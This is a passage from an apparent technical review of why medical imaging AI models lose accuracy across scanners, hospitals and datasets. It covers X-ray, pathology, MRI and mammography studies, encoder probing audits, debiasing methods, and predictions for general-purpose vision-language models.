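The exact split of the loss is much less certain. Each test set has only 47 positive and 47 negative images, and the sets contain different patients. The median age was 61 in the first hospital's Fujifilm set and 68 in the second's. If the GE score was 0.5, a standard formula for the error of an AUROC gives margins of about ±0.13, ±0.15 and ±0.16 for the three steps, far wider than the published margins. By that calculation, the total loss (0.335 ± 0.14) is clearly real, but any single step could be due to chance.

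The losses must add up to 0.335 because each step starts where the previous one ended. A different order of steps might have split the total differently. The network's score had already fallen to about 0.65 before the GE step, and it could hardly do worse than guessing, so the loss at that step could not have been much larger.

A tester could separate the effect of the GE detector's linear response from that of the machine's image processing by converting the GE images to a logarithmic scale and rerunning the same network. Any recovery in performance would be due to the response function.

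A network trained on 300 images from one machine also cannot learn which differences between machines to ignore. When the researchers replaced about a third of the training images with GE images, the AUROC on the first hospital's Fujifilm images fell by 0.080. They suggest training a separate algorithm for each device model. But the AUROC may have fallen only because the network had too few images to learn from two kinds of machine at once.

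### The same slides on three scanners

A larger study of tissue slides found almost no loss from changing the scanner. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts from a stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. They trained it on 5,174 slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and tested it elsewhere.

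| Hospital | Scanner | Scans | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | Philips | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Aperio | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Pramana | 259 | 0.884 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | Hamamatsu | 95 | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | Two Aperio models | 76 | 0.808 |

The three Mount Sinai groups are rescans of one collection, but they do not contain exactly the same slides because some failed on the Aperio or Pramana scanner. The 224 slides that went through all three scanners make up 76% of the Philips group, 93% of the Aperio group and 86% of the Pramana group. The largest difference between scanners, 0.014, could therefore come from the missing slides. Either way, the scanner had little effect on how well the model ranked these patients.

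Individual scores changed more between scanners than the AUROC did. On the 224 shared slides, the correlation between scores was 0.94 for Aperio and Pramana, but only 0.83 between Philips and either of the others. The model is meant to spare some patients a rapid genetic test, and at the strictest setting, a score below 0.004 counts as negative without that test. Rescanning a slide on a different scanner could therefore move a borderline patient across this threshold even if the AUROC stayed the same.

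Work on the same mutation supports this concern. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and compared five pathology encoders. On the 224 test specimens, the raw scores for one specimen typically varied between scanners by 32% to 45% of their average. That measure becomes very large when the average is close to zero, so it does not show how many diagnoses would change. In prostate cancer, the practical effect looks small. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared three models' grades for the same slides on three scanners. Most slides kept their grade, and most of the others moved by one step.

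The lower scores in Gothenburg and Munich are harder to explain. Gothenburg used a Hamamatsu scanner, a make absent from both the training data and the Mount Sinai test, so the effect of the hospital can't be separated from that of the scanner. Munich used the same scanner lines as the training hospital, which makes a scanner effect less likely there, but its test set is small, with 76 scans from only 41 patients. Gothenburg's set is also small. If a fifth of its 95 slides carried the mutation, the margin of error on its AUROC would be about ±0.13, which is larger than the gap between its AUROC and Mount Sinai's.

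The mix of specimens can also change a hospital's score. At the training hospital, the AUROC was 0.90 on samples from the original tumour and 0.75 on samples from places where the cancer had spread. This does not explain Gothenburg's score, because its samples came from lung surgery and should have been the easier kind.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The loss linked to the hospital is similar in the two studies. It was 0.098 for the X-ray network, and the gap between Mount Sinai's Philips scans and Gothenburg was also 0.098. The device effect, however, was 0.237 for the X-ray machines but at most 0.014 for the slide scanners.

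Training is probably the main reason. The X-ray network learned from 300 images from one machine. Campanella and colleagues took a model already trained on a large collection of slides and trained it further on thousands of routine slides from two scanner models. Mammography results fit this explanation. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, models trained on one maker's images did significantly better on that maker's images than on others. A model trained on three makers' images generalised best, though it was still weaker on GE images.

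The devices also differ in how much of the imaging process they perform. An X-ray machine produces the whole image, and its detector and software determine how bright each tissue looks. A slide scanner photographs tissue that a laboratory has already cut and stained. Rescanning leaves the stain unchanged, so any effect of staining counts as part of the hospital's effect. A finding that "the device doesn't matter" for slides therefore covers fewer steps of the imaging process than the same finding would for X-rays.

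### People scanned on several machines

MRI researchers have measured the effects of the device and of the participants in the same analysis. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) scanned the same nine healthy men at 12 sites in Japan. They combined these scans with those of 805 patients and healthy volunteers, each scanned at one site. The scans measure how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

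The same nine men travelled to every site, so differences between sites in their scans must come from the machines and their settings. In the larger collection, differences between sites come from both the machines and the participants. Fitting the two datasets together makes it possible to estimate the machines' part from the travellers' scans and attribute the remaining differences in the larger collection to the participants.

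The typical size of the machine effect was 0.041, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for the participant effect and 0.030 to 0.038 for the effect of a psychiatric disorder, so the machine changed the measurements more than the illness did. The largest contributor was a scan setting, the direction in which the machine encodes position, followed by the manufacturer. The study measured brain signals rather than a model's accuracy, and because the travellers were healthy and aged 24 to 32, it can't show whether a machine also changes how disease looks.

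Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, used scans of one man from 116 machines, and note that such data are almost never available. Software measured the volume of nine parts of his brain, and the results varied by 4% to 9% depending on the part.

However, a difference between machines need not affect the answer. Avci and colleagues corrected MRI scans of volunteers who had visited several sites. After the correction, a classifier's accuracy at naming the site fell from 0.79 to 0.42, but the error in predicting a person's age barely changed (8.80 years before, 8.89 after).

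### How prevalence alone changes the results

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals, and each hospital tests 1,000 patients. At one hospital, 20% of the patients have the disease, and at the other, 2% do.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive calls | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 69% | 16% |
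| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.26 |

In general, with prevalence p,

share of positive calls that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Doctors at the second hospital would see about five false alarms for every true one and might well conclude that the model had failed, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. At the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise to 99.2% for 69% of its alarms to be correct again.

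Prevalence can change even within the same hospital, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and the way researchers select patients among the causes. In practice, sensitivity may also change, because a hospital that screens people without symptoms sees more early and subtle disease than one that treats patients with symptoms.

### When the labels differ

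A model can also seem to fail because two sites define the right answer differently. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted three groups of cancers: 876 found at the screening visit, 336 that appeared before the next visit, and 789 found at that next visit. On the original mammograms, Google's system had flagged 91.3% of the first group and about 25% of each of the others. Across all three groups, it flagged roughly 1,080 of 2,001 cancers, a sensitivity of 54.1%.

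A site that counts only cancers found at screening would report a sensitivity of 91.3% for the same system and images. If the developer used that definition and the new hospital used the longer follow-up, sensitivity would seem to drop by 37 percentage points.

Laboratory tests can create the same illusion. Campanella and colleagues found that a rapid EGFR test detected 91.8% of the mutations that full sequencing found. If a hospital used the rapid test as its reference label, it would count a perfect model's detections of the remaining 8.2% as false alarms. The test hospitals in their study used different sequencing methods, so differences in labelling could explain part of the performance gaps between them.

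*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) tries to calculate how much of a drop in performance comes from labels and how much from images. The models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI scans of 53 patients from four centres, and seven experts had drawn the reference outlines. When the expert changed, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to labelling and 1.6% to image acquisition. When the centre changed, it attributed 2.6% to labelling and 6.5% to acquisition. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9% for the 7.4% average and 9.1% for the 6.5% average.

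The method avoids the problem of a fixed order by averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. For two causes, A and B, the share of A is

½ × [loss from A alone + (loss from both − loss from B alone)].

If a new device alone lowers performance by 0.10, new labels alone lower it by 0.08 and both together lower it by 0.25, the device's share of the drop is ½ × (0.10 + (0.25 − 0.08)) = 0.135 and the labels' share is 0.115. But nobody observes the device change alone. Its effect is estimated by giving more weight to the source images that most resemble the new ones, which needs enough data and a correct account of what causes what.

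Such calculations may also fail to show whether the device caused the loss in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applied a related method to tissue images from five hospitals and attributed most of the loss to changes in the images rather than the labels, but scanners, stains and patients all affect the images. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues has the same limit. It estimates the new site's prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the source images to match, and checks whether the two sets of images still differ. If they do, the cause could be a new scanner or different patients. A new scanner can also distort the outputs used to estimate prevalence.

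### A procedure for attributing a drop

The procedure below starts with the checks that need no new images.

1. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUROC at each site with their margins of error, and count the images that got no answer. If the difference could be due to chance, collect more cases before looking for a cause.
2. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and only the share of correct positive calls, accuracy or F1 has fallen, the cause is prevalence.
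3. If the AUROC is unchanged but the model flags more or fewer healthy patients, the threshold no longer fits. Continue with the next steps to find out why.
4. Use one definition of the right answer at both sites, with the same follow-up. Where experts assign the labels, have the same experts label a mixed sample without knowing the site. Any part of the gap that disappears came from labelling.
5. Compare similar patients, matched on age, sex, severity, type of specimen and department. Any part that disappears now came from the mix of patients.
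6. Sort the remaining cases by device, software version and settings. Compare the same device across sites, then different devices within a site.
7. Confirm a suspected device effect with paired capture. If the model's answers hold steady across devices but the gap between sites remains, look at staining, patient positioning and working habits.
8. If there are enough cases, repeat steps 4 to 6 in another order and report each cause's share as a range.

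Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% across the five services in the older data. The AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, so the threshold no longer suited the new data. A higher cancer rate can't be the main reason, because screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women, and doubling that would add less than one percentage point to the recall rate. The researchers suspect newer machines, among other changes over the eight years between the datasets. The recall rate was higher on the newer Hologic model, so the device is a likely cause, but without paired images they could not tell how much of the increase it caused.

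## What encoders keep about the scanner or camera, and when it does harm

A scanner or camera affects a model's answer through the features the encoder computes from the image. Researchers can check those features for device effects before anyone builds a diagnostic model. A linear probe can usually identify the camera or hospital from them, even when the encoder is otherwise good. This information is often harmless, but it causes errors when the device correlates with the label. Features also fail at a new site when they represent the same content differently there.

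### Camera traces in ordinary photographs

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 encoders using everyday photographs instead of medical images. The encoders had been trained in three ways. Supervised encoders learn from images with category labels. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, largely by matching altered copies of the same image. Image-text encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match images with captions. Many vision-language models use a CLIP-type encoder (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*).

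The researchers first made hard-to-see changes to standard image collections, altering the JPEG compression, the sharpening, the image size or the method of computing new pixels during resizing. They chose the setting for each training image at random, so it was unrelated to what the image showed. A linear probe on the features of the best image-text encoders identified the JPEG setting, the sharpening and the amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. The resizing method was harder to identify.

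The camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so to study camera traces the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr whose files recorded the camera and its settings. The content of these photographs can reveal the camera, since someone who photographs birds, for example, probably uses a long lens. To limit this, the researchers masked the central 95% of each image, which left the encoders unable to recognise the object. They also made sure that no photographer had images in both the training set and the test set.

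When a mask left only the border of each image visible, probes on every image-text encoder identified the camera's maker from nine options with more than 20% accuracy, and some passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The encoders therefore keep some information about the maker, but not enough for these probes to identify it reliably. Accuracy was higher without the mask, probably in part because the probes could also use the image content.

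### When the trace changes the answer

To test whether such traces matter, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a test image's features with those of the training images and picks the most common label among the closest matches. They then varied how they processed the training images relative to each test image.

| Arrangement | Training images of the correct class | Training images of other classes |
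|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same processing as the test image | Same |
| Everything differs | Different | Different |
| Processing agrees with the label | Same | Different |
| Processing conflicts with the label | Different | Same |
| Random mix | Random | Random |

Accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline when everything differed or the processing was random, but it changed much more when the processing agreed or conflicted with the label. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

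This pattern arises because the classifier depends only on which training images are closest to the test image. Their order hardly changes if they all differ from the test image in the same way, but the wrong classes can overtake the right one if only they share the test image's compression setting. Robustness tests usually resemble the "everything differs" arrangement, with clean training images and altered test images, so an encoder can pass one and still fail when the device is a clue to the label. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had such a clue, because one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other. The conflict arrangement is an extreme case, however. It required a separate training set for every test image, and the correlation in real collections is usually weaker.

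They found a similar effect with real cameras, using 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders found nearly every partner when the other images in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but success could drop below 85% when they came from the given photograph's type. All 47 encoders did worse in the second condition, and the gap was largest for the image-text encoders. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), which builds on this work, compares encoders by the size of this gap.

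Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, probably in part because their training alters images less. Self-supervised training changes images' colours, blurs them and crops them, and teaches the encoder to give all versions of an image similar features. Standard CLIP training does much less of this. Ramos and colleagues tested the explanation by training a CLIP-type encoder with and without random changes to colour and blur. The changes greatly reduced both the processing traces and their effect on object recognition. They also reduced camera traces, but less consistently. The explanation is incomplete, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, retains less information about JPEG compression than CLIP even though its training does not alter images heavily either.

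### Two controls that every probe needs

Ramos and colleagues compared only trained encoders. Rahbar (2026) shows in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* that a probe can succeed on such an encoder even if the encoder did not learn to recognise the device during training.

Rahbar tested three versions of one network for three-dimensional scans. The first was pretrained (given general training before any specific task) on about 41,000 brain MRI scans. The second was trained on CT scans, and the third had random weights and no training. Rahbar used probes on their features to predict at which of six sites each of 546 people in an autism study had their MRI scan. Rahbar also shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave these directly to a probe, without a network.

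The scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With K sites,

score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

so a balanced accuracy of 0.963 across six sites gives a score of 0.956.

| Input to the probe | Site score, first study | Site score, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on CT | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 | 0.88 |
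| Shrunken raw scan | 0.95 | Not reported |

The second study used six other sites. Splitting the people differently into training and test groups could change a score by 0.03 to 0.05, so most of these differences mean little. The site signal was already in the scans, and it could be detected even when they were shrunk to a very coarse picture of the head. The same shrunken scans gave a score of only 0.33 for sex and explained 7% of the variation in age.

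"Site" here includes the people scanned as well as the machine. In the deeper layers, at least 95% of the site score remained after adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis, so those three attributes explain little of it. Head movement or other unrecorded differences could still contribute.

An audit needs both the untrained network and the raw image as controls, to test whether the result required training and whether it required a network at all. The untrained network is not enough on its own because it can destroy information. Rahbar found this with measurements of brain activity from the same study. A probe on the raw measurements explained 51% of the variation in age, but after one layer of random weights it explained only about 5%. A trained model that explained 40% would far outperform the untrained network, yet its features would still predict age less well than the raw data. With only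 the raw data for comparison, a tester might credit training with an advantage that came from the network's design.

Rahbar's result is consistent with the one on photographs, because the trace comes from the image and training can either preserve it or teach the encoder to discard it. Cleaner training data alone may not remove the site signal, since the signal does not come from a fault in the training.

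Rahbar also tested whether pretraining made sex, age and diagnosis easier to predict. Pretraining improved prediction by at least 0.05 in only one of 30 comparisons, and that difference was within the normal variation. A single split of the data had suggested five such improvements, so audits of this kind should be repeated over many splits. Both pretrained networks share one design, so pretraining may still add site information in other networks.

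### Why features fail on a new dataset

If nearly every encoder reveals the site, a site probe cannot explain why some encoders work at a new hospital and others do not. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, looked for the cause in 4,167 MRI scans from 17 public brain datasets. They compared eight representations (ways of turning a scan into a list of features), of which seven used a neural network and one used 26 simple image statistics.

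Disease labels barely overlapped between the datasets, so the study used a label they all shared, the MRI sequence. This is the scan setting that determines which tissues look bright. The four sequences were T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. A linear probe was trained to recognise them on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one. The main results come from the ten datasets that contained more than one sequence.

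The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the representations and for a control with random weights. Guessing would give 0.06 for identifying the dataset and, when all four sequences are present, 0.25 for identifying the sequence. The last column is explained below.

| Encoder | Naming the dataset | Sequence, within a dataset | Sequence, on a new dataset | Direction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
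| MedicalNet | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 3DINO with random weights | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Every encoder distinguished the sequences well within a dataset, so the information needed to tell them apart was clearly available. 3DINO revealed the dataset most clearly and also worked best on new datasets, so a strong dataset signal was not the cause of failure.

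That left two explanations. Each dataset might be in a different part of the feature space, with the sequences arranged in the same way around its centre. Or the arrangement might differ, so that moving from T2 to T1 changes different features in different datasets.

To measure the arrangement, Luu and Tuchinov first averaged the features of each sequence m within each dataset d, which gives μ(d, m). The average of these over the sequences is the dataset's centre, c(d). The offset of a sequence is the step from the centre to its average:

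o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d)

They then compared each offset in the new dataset, h, with the average offset of the same sequence in the training datasets, ō(m):

C(h) = average over m of cos(o(h, m), ō(m))

The cosine is 1 when two offsets point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. C(h) is the direction consistency.

The second tool is the centring test, which subtracts each dataset's centre from its features and runs the probe again. This should repair the failure if the datasets' features differ only by a shift. A small example with two features and two sequences shows why it cannot repair the failure when the direction that separates the sequences differs between datasets. The probe learns from dataset A, where the first feature is positive for T1 scans and negative for T2 scans.

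| Dataset | T1 average | T2 average | T1 after centring | T2 after centring | Consistency with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | |
| B | (6, 3) | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (5, 4) | (5, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| D | (4, 3) | (6, 3) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |

Before centring, the rule calls every average in B, C and D a T1 scan, because all the first features are positive. Centring repairs B completely. In C, the first feature is now zero for both sequences, so the rule can only guess. In D, it gets both wrong. Subtracting the same centre from both averages leaves the difference between them unchanged:

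(μ₁ − c) − (μ₂ − c) = μ₁ − μ₂

If that difference points in the wrong direction, shifting the features cannot correct it. Correcting it would require rotating the features, and finding the right rotation generally takes labels from the new dataset.

In the real data, centring did not significantly improve recognition of the sequence for any encoder, even when it used the new dataset's labels to find that dataset's exact centre. Direction consistency had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on new datasets, across 110 combinations of encoder and dataset. Part of that correlation is built in, because the score uses the new dataset's labels. But a version calculated only from the training datasets also correlated with the encoders' later success (0.69, from 11 encoders and controls).

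Consistent directions are not enough. BrainIAC scored 0.46 and still did poorly, because the differences between its sequences were small compared with the spread within each one.

BrainIAC and BrainFM learned from brain scans, but neither did significantly better on new datasets than an untrained network. The two most successful encoders had learned from scans of many organs. This suggests that variety in the training data matters more than a match with the target organ, which agrees with a mammography benchmark that Luu and Tuchinov cite, though the comparison covers only two encoders of each type. Image preparation mattered too. Changing the brightness scaling of MedicalNet's input images raised its accuracy on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60, a larger gain than any later correction to its features produced.

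### Removing the dataset signal

A common proposal is to remove the hospital or dataset signal from the features. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the dataset and removes the feature directions it uses. LEACE removes the linear dataset signal in one calculation. CORAL gives every dataset's features the same average and spread. Adversarial training adjusts the features to make a second network fail at predicting the dataset.

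| Encoder | Sequence accuracy on new datasets | After INLP | After LEACE | After CORAL | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

None of the 32 combinations of method and representation brought a significant improvement, and seven did significant harm. The deletion itself often worked. For the seven networks, LEACE lowered accuracy at naming the dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26, but it also lowered accuracy at recognising the sequence, within the training datasets, by 0.14 to 0.24. Removing the same number of random directions lowered sequence accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.05.

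Luu and Tuchinov conclude that the features do not store the dataset and the sequence separately. If the difference between T2 and T1 features varies across datasets, it also helps to identify the dataset, and removing one signal damages the other. The mix of datasets may have added to the loss, because seven of the 17 contained a single sequence, so recognising the sequence already narrows down the dataset.

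The results for sex were slightly better. Across the ten datasets that recorded it, accuracy on a new dataset ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. For the 26 image statistics, centring raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61 and CORAL raised it to 0.65, both significant gains, so part of that failure was a simple shift, as in dataset B above. The gains for the networks were smaller and not significant, and several networks reached at least 0.65 without correction. Alignment can be worth trying when centring improves accuracy in a test on labelled datasets, but these results are weak evidence for using it routinely.

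Removing site information can also do damage that a classification test misses. Rahbar deleted the site directions from a network that outlines brain structures, then tested it at new sites. Deleting them at all five stages of the network reduced the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Deleting random directions left the overlap at 0.83. Deleting the site directions only at the last stage did no harm.

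The same trade-off appears in models that combine X-rays with reports. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* tested three ways of hiding the source of a chest X-ray, and the method that hid it best also reduced accuracy the most. However, the source labels came from data folder names and may not correspond to hospitals.

### Hospital traces in tissue slides

Pathology has the most direct evidence that hospital traces cause wrong predictions. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. Linear probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

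The researchers then looked at the 50 patches with the most similar features to each patch and defined a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre), with both counts summed over all patches.

If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, R is 0.75. Values above 1 mean that the cancer type influences similarity more than the centre does. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74, although it is a newer version of an encoder that scored 0.84.

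Testers who copy this index should leave out patches from the same slide. These share both the cancer type and the centre, so they add equally to both counts and pull the ratio towards 1. In the example, if nine of the 50 neighbours came from the same slide, leaving them out would lower R from 0.75 to 21/31, or 0.68.

De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier on breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours that led to a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the test patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. The classifier was often matching patches by centre rather than by cancer. This is the conflict arrangement of Ramos and colleagues, occurring in real hospital data.

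*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres with a benchmark called PathoROB. All 20 encoders had robustness deficits, but the sizes varied widely. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue. PathoROB's scores are not on the same scale as the ratios above. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an alternative measure, which ranked 20 encoders similarly on three benchmarks.

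Encoders trained on images and text reports were among the most robust on PathoROB, along with larger encoders trained on more varied data. In photographs, however, image-text encoders were the most sensitive to the camera. Pathology reports may direct training towards the tissue, or the pathology image-text encoders may have had better data. In either case, the training method alone does not predict how strongly an encoder will respond to a device in another field.

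Kömen and colleagues found that corrections after training considerably reduced hospital-related errors but did not eliminate them. This is more encouraging than the MRI results, probably because the failures differ. If a classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut, weakening the hospital signal removes the shortcut. Weakening the signal does not help when the features represent the content itself differently at each site. De Jong and colleagues are also sceptical of removing the hospital signal completely, because patients differ between hospitals, so the signal overlaps with real biology.

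Changing the encoder itself may work better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten pathology encoders additional training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains, which raised their average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this training, the features of Phikon-v2 grouped breast-cancer slides by scanner, so three hospitals with the same scanner model fell into one group. Afterwards, the features grouped the slides by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though the training had included none of those hospitals. Performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 slide-level tasks. The researchers work for the company that publishes the improved encoders, and a higher PathoROB score does not by itself show how many errors the training would prevent at a new hospital.

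### What an audit offers someone who has only an API

A tester with access to the features can run all these checks, and the most useful is a probe tested on a site that supplied none of its training data. Measuring how much the features change when the capture changes is not enough. Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *REFORM-3D*, resampled the same CT scan to different slice spacings and compared two encoders. One encoder's features changed less, but classifiers trained on them at one spacing worked less well at another. Features that are nearly the same for every scan would also change very little, but they would be useless.

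These checks can't be run through an API that returns only text. Testing a public encoder such as CLIP instead is a poor substitute, because the provider may use a different encoder and sensitivity varies widely between encoders. The encoder's features also aren't enough to predict the whole model's answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that the necessary visual evidence was present inside the model in 84% of the errors made by one vision-language model, LLaVA, and 70% of those made by another, Qwen. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that such evidence can be available in a model's middle layers but have little effect on the answer. A model with a good encoder can therefore still misread the image. Conversely, Takishita and colleagues found that in three models with CLIP-type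 encoders, the language part could largely make up for weakened visual features.

API users can use published audits mainly to decide what to test. JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing had the strongest effects on photographs, and anyone can vary them before sending an image. If the prompt includes labelled example images, the positive and negative examples should come from the same devices, since the model might otherwise match images by device. A hospital can also ask the provider for probe results from the actual encoder, with entire sites held out and both of Rahbar's controls. A statement that the encoder "does not recognise the scanner" would be much weaker evidence, because 3DINO was the best at recognising which dataset an image came from and still performed best on new datasets.

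## How far the imaging record predicts failures of general-purpose models

Most evidence about how models perform at new hospitals or on new devices comes from classifiers trained on labelled medical images. Few published tests of recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models report results by hospital, scanner or camera, and those that do are small or change several things at once. Testers therefore have to decide how much to rely on the older evidence. Probably only some of it applies to general-purpose models, and one way to find out which parts do is to use it to make predictions that testing could prove wrong.

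### Why the failures might carry over

A scanner changes the image before any model receives it. Suppose healthy tissue on machine A and early disease on machine B produce the same pixels. A model that gets only the pixels has to give both patients the same result, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, regardless of its size or training. Exact matches are rare, since other parts of an image often reveal the machine, but near matches cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Lu and colleagues found an example in mammograms, where the same grey value represented different tissue on two machines.

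General-purpose models may also share components with the models that failed. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists the image encoders of eight open models. Four use CLIP or the similar SigLIP, which belong to the family that Ramos and colleagues found most sensitive to the camera. OpenAI and Google have not published the encoders of GPT-4o and Gemini, so we can only guess whether those models share these components.

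Public medical images come from a few hospitals, and researchers reuse the same collections. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 encoders, seven of them trained on EMBED, a mammogram collection from Emory University in the United States. If the makers of general-purpose models also use such collections, their models may have been trained on billions of photographs but on mammograms from only a few hospitals.

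### Why they might not

Many of the best-known failures came from fitting a model to one hospital's labels. A prompted model is not fitted this way, so it has no equivalent of the training set from which the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues learned to use the hospital as a clue.

A mammography study shows how much this step can matter. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, trained linear probes on the features of MammoCLIP, an encoder made for mammograms. Probes trained on one dataset had an average F1 score of 0.73 for diagnosis on that dataset and 0.32 on the others. A probe trained on all the datasets together scored 0.65. The encoder was the same each time, so its features held much of the necessary information, and fitting the probe to a single dataset caused much of the loss. (The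 0.65 is not an external score, because the pooled probe had training images from every dataset.)

General-purpose models are also trained on far more varied images. The X-ray network of Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues was trained on images from a single machine. Training on a large part of the web exposes a model to many kinds of blur, compression and lighting, and probably to X-rays from many manufacturers.

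Unlike ordinary classifiers, general-purpose models can take in and produce text. A user can tell the model which machine took the image and how old the patient is, and the model can output a warning that the image is too poor to read.

There is little evidence so far that models use this ability well. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners. The models did very well on multiple-choice questions, but the four tested without answer options got only 14% to 30% of the GE questions right. These results suggest that the models had limited knowledge of particular machines, although questions about running a scanner don't test knowledge of what its images look like.

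Step-by-step reasoning also has mixed effects. It raised Gemini's accuracy from 64% to 73% on the hardest photographs in OODBench, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92% to 78% on ordinary photographs.

The two sides disagree mainly about what caused the past failures. Lost detail or altered contrast should reduce any model's performance, whereas a shortcut learned from one hospital's labels should affect only models trained on those labels. Both causes could have contributed to most of the recorded drops in performance.

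### Five predictions

| Prediction from the imaging record | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls at new sites | Scores at new sites are higher as often as they are lower |
| The ranking of models survives better than their level | The level holds while the order changes |
| Broad training helps more than training in the matching field | Models trained in the field do better at outside sites |
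| Subtle findings suffer more than global ones | Both lose the same amount |
| One model's weak spots reveal another's | Sites that are hard for one model are no harder for the next |

The first prediction needs care because nobody outside the provider knows which sites are new to a general-purpose model. Testers can instead check whether accuracy differs between sites by more than chance would explain, and whether it is lower on private collections than on public ones.

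### Corrupted images, unusual content and new sites

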